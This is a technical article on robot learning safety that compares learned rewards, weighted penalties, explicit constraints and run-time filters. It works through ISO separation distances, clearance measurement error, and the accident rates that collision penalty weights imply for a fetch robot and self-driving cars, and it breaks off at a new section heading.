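# Safety Terms in Robot Learning: Learned Reward or Explicit Constraint

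## The choice and the concepts it needs

In robot learning, machines acquire their behaviour through training instead of line-by-line programming. The training needs a measure of good behaviour, usually a number called the reward, which a computer calculates at every moment of a run. Training changes the robot's behaviour to raise that number. Designers can include safety in the reward, along with everything else people like about a run, or they can set a separate constraint, a limit that applies however well the robot performs otherwise. Researchers disagree about which is better, and the choice also affects how much an outsider can later find out about the robot.

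Suppose a robot arm on a wheeled base fetches objects, such as cups from a shelf, in a room where people walk about. Its makers trained it partly on a score for completed deliveries and partly on the judgements of people who watched pairs of recorded runs and picked the better one. The robot should also avoid hitting people and keep some distance from them, but it is difficult to decide how to build these requirements into its training.

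### Reward, cost and constraint

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each situation. Here the situation is the readings from the cameras and joint sensors, and an action is a small movement of the wheels and arm. In this example the robot takes ten actions a second. At each step the training software assigns a reward, which is a single number. In the simplest version the reward is 10 when the robot hands over the cup and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run.

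Most researchers discount that sum by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ (gamma) is a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, a delivery after ten seconds adds 3.66 to the return and a delivery after twelve seconds adds 2.99. If the robot spent the two extra seconds driving around somebody, the detour reduced its return by 0.67, a penalty that nobody chose. So a reward with no safety term can still lead the robot to drive closer to people.

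The ordinary objective in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the runs that the policy might produce:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

A cost is a safety quantity that the software counts separately from the reward. For the fetch robot it might be 1 at every step in which the clearance to a person, the shortest distance between them and any part of the robot, is under half a metre, and 0 otherwise. A constraint is a limit on a cost or a state that the policy must respect however much reward it would gain by breaking it. With a limit *d* on the expected cost, the objective becomes:

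$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

This model is the constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because what happens next depends only on the current state and action). In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) allow any number of costs, each with its own threshold, so the robot could have one limit for crowding people and another for bumping furniture. OpenAI, which adopted the same model for its research on safe exploration, gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for getting from A to B quickly and constrained to meet traffic safety standards.

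The limit in the formula applies to an average. Suppose *d* is 1 and the cost has no discount. A policy can then complete nineteen runs out of twenty without coming near anyone, spend two seconds within half a metre of a person on the twentieth, and satisfy the constraint exactly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, notes that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee safety on an individual run. It also notes that the cost can have its own discount, so that later violations count for less, which seems hard to defend when the violation is a collision.

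Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists several stricter requirements, including a cap on the probability of any violation and a requirement that the robot never leave a safe set of states. These guarantee different things, and a reader cannot tell from the word "constraint" alone which guarantee a designer has made.

### From comparisons to a reward

People who pick the better of two recordings have not given either of them a number, so the comparisons need some further machinery before a robot can train on them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It treats each recording as having a hidden total value and turns the difference between two totals into a probability of preferring one:

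$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

Here R̂(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over recording A. Two recordings with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an equivalent form, in which each option has a positive "strength" and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

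To fit a reward model, engineers start with a neural network whose rewards are more or less arbitrary. They add up its rewards for each recording in a pair, and the formula converts the two totals into a predicted chance that a person would prefer A. If the person chose A, training adjusts the network to raise this chance. After enough pairs, the network's rewards are roughly those that make the recorded choices most probable, which statisticians call a maximum-likelihood fit. The policy then trains on these predicted rewards as it would on any others.

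Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a reward can be learned from human comparisons with little human effort. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players using contractors' comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, or half an hour to five hours of work. The policy kept producing new clips while people judged the old ones, so the reward model could catch up with new behaviour. The team also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, because people sometimes err even when one clip is plainly better.

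A rater might compare two recordings of the fetch robot. In one, it brings the cup in ten seconds but brushes past somebody; in the other, it takes twelve seconds and keeps well clear. The rater picks the slower run, and the database stores the choice without the reason. The rater may have cared about the passer-by, or the fast run may have ended with the robot setting the cup down too hard. Fitting the reward spreads the credit over whatever differed between the clips, and only further comparisons can narrow down which differences mattered.

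### Where a safety term can live

There are five places for it.

1. Inside a reward learned from preferences. Raters mark down runs in which the robot crowds somebody, and the reward model picks this up along with speed, smoothness and anything else they noticed. No separate safety term exists.

2. As a hand-weighted penalty. The designer measures closeness and subtracts it from the reward with a chosen weight *w*, so that the robot trains on *r* − *wc*. Suppose that the direct route to the handover keeps the robot within half a metre of a person for five steps, midway through the run. At a weight of 0.1 the shortcut still yields the higher return; at 0.3 the detour does.

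3. As a separately learned cost or limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, fit a cost function to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, a lower cost now meaning a better run. They also collect a plain safe-or-unsafe label for each run, which tells the model where the limit lies. Lindner and colleagues work from demonstrations instead: drivers head for different destinations, but all keep their distance from other cars, and the shared part becomes the constraint.

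4. As an explicit limit in training. The designer writes down the cost and the budget *d*, and the training algorithm looks for the best policy that stays within it. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) takes this route, in part because it needs few changes to a standard training algorithm.

5. As a run-time safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action while the robot works and changes it if it would break a limit. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, attach such a layer to existing vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a verbal instruction. The layer uses a control barrier function, a formula for the margin left before a breach that restricts how fast any action may use the margin up.

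Other papers divide the field differently. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) has only two groups, methods that act during training and filters that act during execution. *LEARN* (2025), a paper on flying robots, sorts the methods that combine learning with safe control into four families. One of these uses a safety filter to shape the reward during training, then leaves the filter off the finished robot. The five-way list is useful here because it separates hand-written rewards from fitted ones, and an auditor would need to ask quite different questions about each.

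Designers increasingly combine the places. Bista describes three ways to join a filter to a learned policy. Designers can add the filter only at deployment, but then the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. They can also run the filter during training, which makes exploration safer but may leave the policy dependent on it. Or training can account for how much the filter corrects the policy's actions, so that the policy learns to propose safe ones itself. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) takes this third approach for humanoid robots that already have a filter.

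### The opening case on each side

The argument for learning safety from people begins with the gaps in written rules. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write a suitable reward in terms of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, apply this to safety. They argue that designers focus on finishing the task and inadvertently omit aims that are implicit or hard to formalise, such as the margins a considerate driver leaves. Li and colleagues add that some of these aims are subjective, and that a full set of constraints takes too much work to construct, even with dedicated engineering.

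The half-metre rule for the fetch robot shows the problem. The rule is the same whether the robot is carrying a cushion or a knife, and whether or not the person has seen it coming. It also forbids the handover itself, since nobody can take a cup from half a metre beyond their reach. Anyone watching a recording would spot these flaws at once, even if they hadn't thought of them beforehand.

Those who favour explicit limits worry about what a robot will do when safety and success count toward one total. Bista gives the example of a collision penalty of −100. A robot may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer scaled the penalty wrongly, or if the robot estimates future reward poorly in situations it has rarely met. A designer who writes the penalty by hand at least chooses its size. In a learned reward, the trade-off between saving a second and crowding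 a person depends on which clips the raters happened to see and how the model fit their judgments, so the robot can sacrifice safety without anyone having decided that it should.

Some direct evidence supports explicit constraints. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to find an object and pick it up, and counted safety violations in each run. With task reward alone, the robot succeeded in 60.5% of attempts and averaged 43.4 violations. Subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward reduced the average to 18.2, but also reduced success to 45%. With an explicit constraint on violations, the robot succeeded in 63.7% of attempts and averaged 8.1 violations. The task is close to the fetch robot's, although the hazards were tight corners, fragile objects and dangerous equipment rather than moving people.

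The same experiment also shows that a limit can be explicit without anyone having considered whether it is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost that the task-only robot settled at, which is a reasonable convention for an experiment but hardly a judgement about how many collisions a household should tolerate. Training also does not always produce the behaviour that the formula specifies. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), methods of this kind often leave residual violations or make the robot overly cautious.

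Some of the disagreement goes away if one treats where the definition of "unsafe" comes from and whether reward can outweigh safety as separate questions. Li and colleagues try to get the definition from people's comparisons and use a constraint to prevent safety from being traded for reward. The remaining disagreement is largely empirical. Comparisons may carry too little information about rare, severe harms, penalty weights are hard to set, and written limits may cover too little of what people care about. How much each of these problems matters probably varies with the hazard.

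### What an audit is

Here, an audit is an outsider's check of the goals and rules a system was given and whether it follows them. The outsider could be a regulator, an insurer or a hospital considering buying the robot. A robot can fail the audit by ignoring a sensible clearance rule or by following a rule that doesn't account for people.

How much the auditor can check depends on what the developer can show. An objective term is a separately measured part of the objective, such as progress, energy or clearance. A scalar return is a single total that adds task and safety together. Suppose one fetch robot earns 90 points for deliveries and loses 10 for crowding people, and another earns 120 and loses 40. Both have a scalar return of 80, so an auditor who sees only the totals will rate them equal. Bista advises against ever evaluating safe reinforcement learning by final reward alone.

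Filters make it harder to judge a policy by the robot's behaviour. *Physical AI* defines a violation as an unmet requirement and calls for evaluators to attribute violations separately to the policy and to the safeguards around it. A robot may go a month without touching anyone because its policy keeps a good distance, or because its filter stops it forty times a day. The contact count is zero in both cases, but evaluators can tell them apart by checking a log of the filter's corrections.

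## Stating collision avoidance and human clearance as measurements

Whether a safety term is part of the reward or a separate constraint, the software needs a number, so "do not hit things" and "keep clear of people" have to be restated as measurements. Someone has to choose a quantity that the robot or its simulator can compute, set a limit for it, and decide how strictly the limit applies. That last decision is easy to leave unstated. Factory engineers have settled much of this for their own machines, and their answers are a good starting point for a robot that fetches cups near passers-by.

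### Distance, force and time

The most direct measure is the signed distance between robot and obstacle. It is positive while there is a gap, zero at contact, and negative where two shapes overlap, as they can in a simulator. Clearance, the smallest such distance over the whole robot, is harder to compute for a person than for a table, because people change shape. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, used a neural network that takes a person's posture and returns the approximate distance from any point in the room to the body. They chose points *p* on the robot, gave each a threshold δ, and required at every step that

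$$\delta_i - d(p_i) \le 0$$

In the demonstration, a real robot brought a cup of water to a person who was looking at a phone and ignoring the robot. When the person reached for an orange, the robot moved out of the way and kept the cup upright.

The threshold can differ between people and things. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, argue for smaller distances around machines such as driverless carts, since hitting one costs only money. The robot must then tell people from machines. Their thermal cameras could detect a person up to four metres away.

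Distance does not measure how much a contact would hurt. For that, engineers use contact force, and one industrial method, power and force limiting, lets a moving robot touch a person as long as the contact stays below a threshold. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) converts a permitted force into a top speed:

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

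Here *k* is the stiffness of the contact, and *m_r* and *m_h* are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. The formula treats the body part as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the impact. With a permitted force of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and masses of 10 and 40 kg (illustrative figures), the robot may move at up to 0.34 m/s.

Pressure can matter as well as force. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) drove a robot arm into a measuring device ten times at each of five speeds. Force largely determined the safe speed when the arm moved towards the worker, but pressure also mattered when the arm came down from above and could trap a hand.

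Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A robot one metre from a person and closing at 0.5 m/s is two seconds from collision. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner favour this measure over distance for self-driving cars, because a short time to collision calls for an immediate response and a small gap may not. For example, a robot parked beside a chair has little clearance but is not about to hit it. Time to collision can also miss a risk that distance would show. If a robot passes a person's elbow at a constant five centimetres, the gap is not closing, but the two could collide if the person turns round.

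### The separation distance in the industrial standards

Factory engineers combine distance with speed. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows down as a person approaches, so that it has stopped by the time the person could reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the smallest acceptable gap, the protective separation distance, as a sum of six terms:

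$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The table shows the sum for a robot moving at 1.0 m/s that takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *S_h* | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| *S_r* | How far the robot travels before its brakes act: 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
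| *S_s* | Braking distance | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can enter the sensed area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| *Z_d* | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| *Z_r* | Error in the robot's own position, small enough to ignore here | 0 m |
| *S_p* | Total | 1.19 m |

More than half of the total is the distance the person walks. The robot can still reduce the total by slowing down, since a slower robot stops sooner. At a robot speed of 0.5 m/s with the same brakes, the total falls to 0.79 m.

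Engineers can also run the calculation backwards, from the present gap *S* to the highest permissible speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual form, which rearranges to

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S-C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

where *v_h* is the person's speed, *a* the robot's deceleration, *T_r* its reaction time, and *C* now includes the sensing error. For the robot in the table the limit is 1.0 m/s at a gap of 1.19 m, 0.52 m/s at 0.8 m, and 0.23 m/s at 0.6 m. At 0.46 m the robot must stand still.

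This improves on a fixed half-metre rule, but it still prevents the handover, because the robot stops before anyone can take the cup. Bricher and Müller avoid this by switching measures. Once a person is too close for full speed, the robot continues at a speed that keeps any contact within the force and pressure limits. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) uses three controllers, each with its own definition of "safe". The first stops the robot completely before any contact, the second allows contact at low speed, and the third keeps the contact force low.

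The required separation depends heavily on how fast the designer assumes people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates a separation of only 0.35 m for a slow arm in a small workspace, assuming a top human speed of 0.8 m/s. At the 1.6 m/s that the standards prescribe for walking, the same sum gives 0.53 m. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the table's total from 1.19 m to 1.75 m.

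It also depends on the robot stopping as predictably as a factory arm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot's stopping time varies with its balancing policy and with where it is in its stride, so engineers can only measure the worst case and use that. Retraining a learned balancing policy could change the safe distance.

Large protective distances can reduce productivity, which helps explain why designers are tempted to shorten them. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe the trade-off in working factories. A wide protective zone lets the robot move fast, but people walking past keep entering the zone and stopping the robot. A narrow zone causes fewer interruptions but requires harsher braking or a slower robot. They recorded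 where workers went over several shifts and proposed a new zone for the safety engineer to review. In one cell the distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, which still met the separation requirement, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

The formula has more formal weight than it did in 2016. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 moved the distance formulas into a binding annex. The force and pressure limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, went into an annex that is only informative, although the main text refers to it. The standard does not automatically cover the fetch robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part that contains both annexes, is written for workplaces where only working adults are present.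 It excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can access, and the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile base. For a robot in a home or a hospital corridor, the formula is a sensible engineering rule, but any legal duty has to come from another source.

### Too close to stop

The separation formula reflects a more general distinction between two sets of states, where a state includes speeds as well as positions. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as contact with a person. The unavoidable-failure set, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube, contains the states from which no action can prevent failure.

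Suppose the robot from the table is moving at 1.0 m/s towards a person standing still 0.2 m away, in a corridor too narrow to swerve. It is outside the failure set because it hasn't touched anyone. But it needs 0.25 m to stop, since it travels 0.10 m before the brakes act and another 0.15 m while braking. Even with perfect braking, it hits the person at 0.58 m/s. At 0.3 m/s it could stop within 0.05 m, so 0.2 m would be enough room to stop.

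With the person standing still and braking the only option, the edge of the unavoidable-failure set is at a gap of

$$d = vT_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The second term grows with the square of the speed. At 2.0 m/s the robot needs 0.80 m, over three times as much as at 1.0 m/s. In an open room the robot might also steer away, which would make the true set smaller than this calculation suggests.

No robot can stop a determined person from walking into it, so for a walking person the standard's method aims only for the robot to be stationary when the person reaches it. If failure means that the robot is still moving at that point, the first three terms in the table, which total 0.89 m, mark the worst-case edge of the unavoidable-failure set. The remaining 0.30 m allows for error in the robot's estimate of the person's position.

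This is also why checking the present distance is not enough. Parma and colleagues note that the smallest gap may come partway through braking, so their controller uses the person's acceleration to predict the whole stopping manoeuvre and limits the smallest predicted gap. The usual assumption of a steady approach can be very cautious. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, an arm under the standard speed limit averaged 15% of its programmed speed and completed 41 laps of its task. An arm that used the prediction completed 994, but it could also leave its path to avoid the person, so the gain was not all due to the prediction.

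The distinction also matters for training. If a cost counts only contacts, the robot incurs it after the action that caused the collision, sometimes by half a second or more. Penalizing the robot for entering or approaching the unavoidable-failure set applies the cost to that action directly.

### Four forms of the same requirement

A designer who has settled on half a metre can still mean four different things by it. Writing *d_t* for the clearance at step *t*, and *c_t* for a cost of 1 whenever that clearance is under half a metre:

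- Never: *d_t* ≥ 0.5 at every step of every run.
- With limited probability: the chance that a run contains any breach is at most, say, 5%.
- Limited on average: the expected sum of *c_t* over a run is at most, say, 0.2 steps.
- Less is better: fewer breaches improve the score, and there is no limit.

In a hypothetical example, robots A and B each make 100 deliveries, recorded at ten steps a second. Robot A breaches the half-metre clearance in three runs, twice for half a second and once for three seconds, for a total of 40 steps. Robot B breaches it in ten runs, for one step each time.

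| Form | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fails | Fails |
| In at most 5% of runs | Passes (3%) | Fails (10%) |
| At most 0.2 steps per run on average | Fails (0.4) | Passes (0.1) |
| Less is better, by total steps | Worse | Better |

The probability form favours the robot with rare, long breaches, and the average form favours the one with frequent, brief breaches. Both verdicts are valid, but a hospital that asked for one form could reasonably object to receiving the other. None of the verdicts would change if robot A's three-second breach had ended in a collision, because every form measures only breaches of the half-metre limit. The designer therefore needs a separate limit on contact, probably in a stricter form.

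The forms also differ in what testing can establish. Three breaches in 100 runs is within the 5% limit, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.6%. Even 100 runs without a breach are compatible with a rate of about 3%. No amount of testing can establish that a breach will never happen. That requires an argument from a model of how the robot and the people move, and the argument can fail if the model is inaccurate.

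Published work expresses the same quantity in different forms. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* states the protective separation distance as a condition that must always hold. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* reports how long its arm spent inside that distance and shows that better tuning shortens the time, so it treats the quantity as one where less is better. Liu and colleagues train with a limit at every step, and contrast this with the constrained Markov decision process, which limits an expected total. The rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues review are all of the less-is-better kind. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount for any collision, so it penalizes a gentle bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed and does not penalize a near miss.

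### Estimated and true distance

In practice, all of these limits apply to the distance the robot estimates. If the estimate can be too large by up to ε, the robot must keep an estimated clearance of δ + ε to ensure a true clearance of δ. With an error of up to 0.15 m, a true clearance of 0.5 m requires an estimated clearance of 0.65 m. Without that margin, the robot can satisfy a 0.5 m constraint while standing 0.35 m from a person.

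Bricher and Müller measured ε for a common depth camera. They processed the camera's output with four kinds of neural network and compared the resulting estimates with motion-capture measurements of markers on one test subject. The methods that locate individual body parts had a depth error of up to about 15 cm within four metres of the camera. At six metres the error exceeded half a metre for some parts, such as the upper arm. Increasing ε from 0.10 m to 0.5 m in the worked example raises the separation distance from 1.19 m to 1.59 m.

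Even these figures may be too low for a strict limit. The error bounds are an average offset plus one standard deviation, so if the errors followed a bell curve, about one in six would exceed the bound. The measurements also come from only one subject, a small sample of the people a robot might meet. Slow processing adds to the distance as well, because the person keeps walking while the network runs. At the prescribed walking speed, this delay alone contributed up to nearly 1.4 m in their system.

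A missed detection is worse than an inaccurate one, because no margin makes up for it. In the same tests, the networks often lost track of partly hidden limbs, and one method failed to detect the person at all in certain poses. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and the car began pulling over when it should have stayed where it was. A clearance rule doesn't work if the software locates the person wrongly or fails to detect them.

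### What the measurements leave out

A robot can keep its distance and still frighten people. Himmelsbach and colleagues count psychological harm from threatening movements as part of a worker's safety, but no term in their formula measures it. If the fetch robot passes one person at 0.8 m from the front and another at 0.8 m from behind, the two clearance logs are identical, even if the second person was startled.

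Designers could partly account for surprise with more geometry, such as by doubling the required clearance outside a person's field of view or limiting the robot's speed there. The robot would then have to estimate which way each person is facing, which would add errors. Facing away is also only a rough proxy for being surprised, because whichever way people face, someone who heard the robot coming won't be surprised and someone absorbed in a phone may be.

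A comfortable distance from a robot is even harder to state as a measurement, because it depends on the person. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot waiter. Some diners feel secure with it a foot or two away, while others want it further off. The paper uses this example to argue for learning limits from people's corrections, so it doesn't show how much preferences vary. But any variation is a problem for a single limit. A limit set at the median preference may let the robot come closer than half the people would like, while one set for the most cautious person may leave it unable to get through a busy room.

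One option is to treat injury and comfort separately. In Thumm and colleagues' system, a controller designed to meet the industrial standards guards against injury, regardless of what the user wants. Within the controller's limits, a language model turns the user's spoken or written wishes into preferred motions and chooses among preset controller settings, including separate ones for beginners and experts. Of 18 people who tried the system, 83% agreed that the robot took their preferences into account. However, they had told the robot what they wanted, which a passer-by in a corridor has no chance to do.

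## Setting the weight of a safety penalty in a single reward

When a designer subtracts a weighted safety penalty from the task reward, training favours a risk whenever the expected gain in task reward exceeds the chance of an accident times the weighted penalty. By choosing the weight, the designer therefore also chooses an acceptable accident rate, usually without working out what it is.

### The accident rate behind a penalty

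Suppose the fetch robot earns 10 for a delivery and 0 for staying in its dock, and loses *c* if it hits somebody, which also ends the run. Ignore discounting for now. If a fraction *q* of its trips end in a collision, the average return from setting out is 10(1 − *q*) − *cq*. This equals the 0 it would earn in the dock when

$$q = \frac{10}{10 + c}$$

At any collision rate below break-even, setting out scores better than staying put. With *c* = 100, the penalty in Bista's example, the break-even rate is 9.1%, so a robot that hits somebody on one trip in twelve still scores better by setting out. To lower the break-even rate to one collision in 100,000 trips, the designer needs a penalty of almost exactly one million.

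The break-even rate also depends on the robot's reward for doing nothing. A designer who wants the robot to keep busy might give it a penalty of 5 for staying in the dock. The numerator then becomes 15, and the break-even rate at *c* = 100 rises to 13.6%. If the penalty for idling is larger than the penalty for a collision, the rate exceeds 100%, so even a guaranteed collision scores better than staying in the dock.

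A robot can usually reduce risk without staying in the dock, by going more slowly or taking a longer route. In the earlier example with a discount of 0.99 per step, a two-second detour reduced the return from 3.66 to 2.99. Suppose the direct route risks a collision five seconds in, when discounting has reduced a penalty of 100 to 60.5. The direct route still has the higher expected return if fewer than about 1 in 96 attempts ends in a collision. Few people would accept that collision rate to save two seconds, although a penalty ten times the delivery reward seems severe.

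### The prices designers chose

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this kind of calculation for published rewards, as one of eight checks they propose for reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely, mostly by corresponding with the authors. For nine of the ten, they could compare the reward for crashing halfway to the destination with the reward for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

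It is easy to accidentally write a reward under which crashing scores higher than standing still. If a robot earns 1 point for every metre of progress and loses 5 for a collision, crashing halfway along a 20-metre trip scores 5 and staying parked scores 0. Penalties for delay can have the same effect. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss a car that is stuck behind a stationary obstacle. The penalty for waiting keeps growing while the collision penalty stays the same, so after a long enough wait the car would have scored higher by crashing.

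Knox and colleagues also converted each reward's break-even crash rate into kilometres per collision. By their formula, the fetch robot with a penalty of 100 and trips of 20 metres breaks even at one collision every 210 metres. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving broke even at a crash rate 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

The comparison is rough. The figure for drunk teenagers comes from multiplying the age group's police-reported collision rate by 37, an estimate of the effect of alcohol. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. More importantly, a break-even rate shows how much crashing the reward would still make worthwhile if collisions were hard to avoid. It does not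 predict how often a trained car will crash, because even a small penalty may be enough to prevent most collisions if they are easy to avoid.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error, training a policy, watching it and adjusting the weights until they were satisfied. This probably explains much of the leniency, because a weight chosen to make training go well need not reflect an acceptable crash rate. Knox and colleagues add that such a weight may suit only the algorithm and training length used during tuning.

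How strongly a collision penalty discourages collisions also depends on the other terms in the sum, and 13 of the 19 papers included rewards for habits that usually go with good driving. One such term penalizes changing lanes. It would discourage a car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, and so would work against the collision penalty.

Those papers are now at least five years old, but later reviews give little sign of improvement. When Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024, most designers were still adding the terms together without ranking safety above progress. Many of those who did use weights set them by hand. The only procedure the reviewers found for validating a reward was Knox and colleagues' list, which people have to apply manually. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which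 covers research in the CARLA driving simulator, lists collision penalties among the most common reward terms, but this doesn't show that the penalties are large enough. Hand-tuning is not a reliable way to find the right weights either. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people find it surprisingly difficult to tune even four weights in very simple problems.

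Recent papers differ in how heavily they weight collisions against success. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car earns 1.0 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, but can keep driving afterward. A car that reaches its goal with one collision on every trip therefore earns 0.25 per trip, more than it would by staying parked. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, give a reward of 25 for success and subtract 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If standing still is worth 0, a car breaks even when it hits a pedestrian on 62.5% of trips and succeeds on the rest. However, they also train the car under a separate limit on the risk to all road users, so an auditor who saw only the reward would badly misjudge the design.

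*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) changes the formula instead of the weights. It multiplies the reward for progress by factors for time to collision, lane position, comfort and other criteria. The factor for time to collision can fall as low as 0.1, so a car that drives dangerously close to others may keep only a tenth of its progress reward. The car can't make up the lost reward by speeding, because the formula also caps the progress that counts. The factors never reach zero, so on their own they would still leave a small reward for dangerous progress, but the formula also subtracts penalties for near-critical situations. Collisions are scored separately.

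### Rare accidents and very large penalties

A designer who finds a penalty of 100 too low could raise it to a million, but this makes training difficult. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains why. In its example, an overtaking manoeuvre has a return between −1 and 1 if all goes well and −*r* if there is an accident, which happens with probability *p*. Accidents reduce the average return by *pr*. If *pr* is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can still earn a higher average return, so *r* has to be much larger than 1/*p*. For an accident probability of one in a billion, the penalty must be far above a billion.

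The variance of the return, a measure of how widely it scatters from run to run, then becomes enormous:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2$$

Since *r* must exceed 1/*p*, the variance must also exceed 1/*p*. The return therefore gets noisier as the accident the designer wants to rule out gets rarer.

For the fetch robot, with one collision in 100,000 trips and a penalty of one million, the variance is about ten million. The standard deviation is about 3,160, while a delivery is worth 10. If the training algorithm updates the policy after every 1,000 trips, about 99 batches in 100 contain no collision, so the penalty has no effect on those updates. In the other batch, a single collision lowers the average return by about 1,000, the value of a hundred deliveries. That update then depends mostly on what the robot happened to do in one trip.

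At the break-even rate in this example, the variance works out to exactly 10*c*, which gives the following figures:

| Penalty | Break-even collision rate | Standard deviation of return | Runs needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 11 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,001 | 3,162 | 10,000,000 |

The last column shows how many runs it takes to estimate the average return with a standard error of a tenth of a delivery. Reducing the permitted accident rate a hundredfold requires about a hundred times as many runs.

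Engineers often reduce this kind of noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, so that training responds to how much better or worse than usual a run went. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They also point out that it takes 1/*p* runs on average to see one accident. They instead keep the safety limits outside the learned part of the system.

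The argument applies mainly to the end of training, when collisions are already rare, because a new policy that crashes in one run out of ten provides plenty of examples. The argument also assumes that only an accident triggers the penalty and that danger is as rare in training as on the road. Designers can instead penalize near misses, which happen more often, or replay high-risk experience more frequently, as Li and Okhrin do. Counting collisions as a separate cost would keep their noise out of the estimate of task reward, but it would not produce more collisions to learn from. A constraint that a robot must learn from the same runs therefore has much the same shortage of data.

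### Whether a collision ends the run

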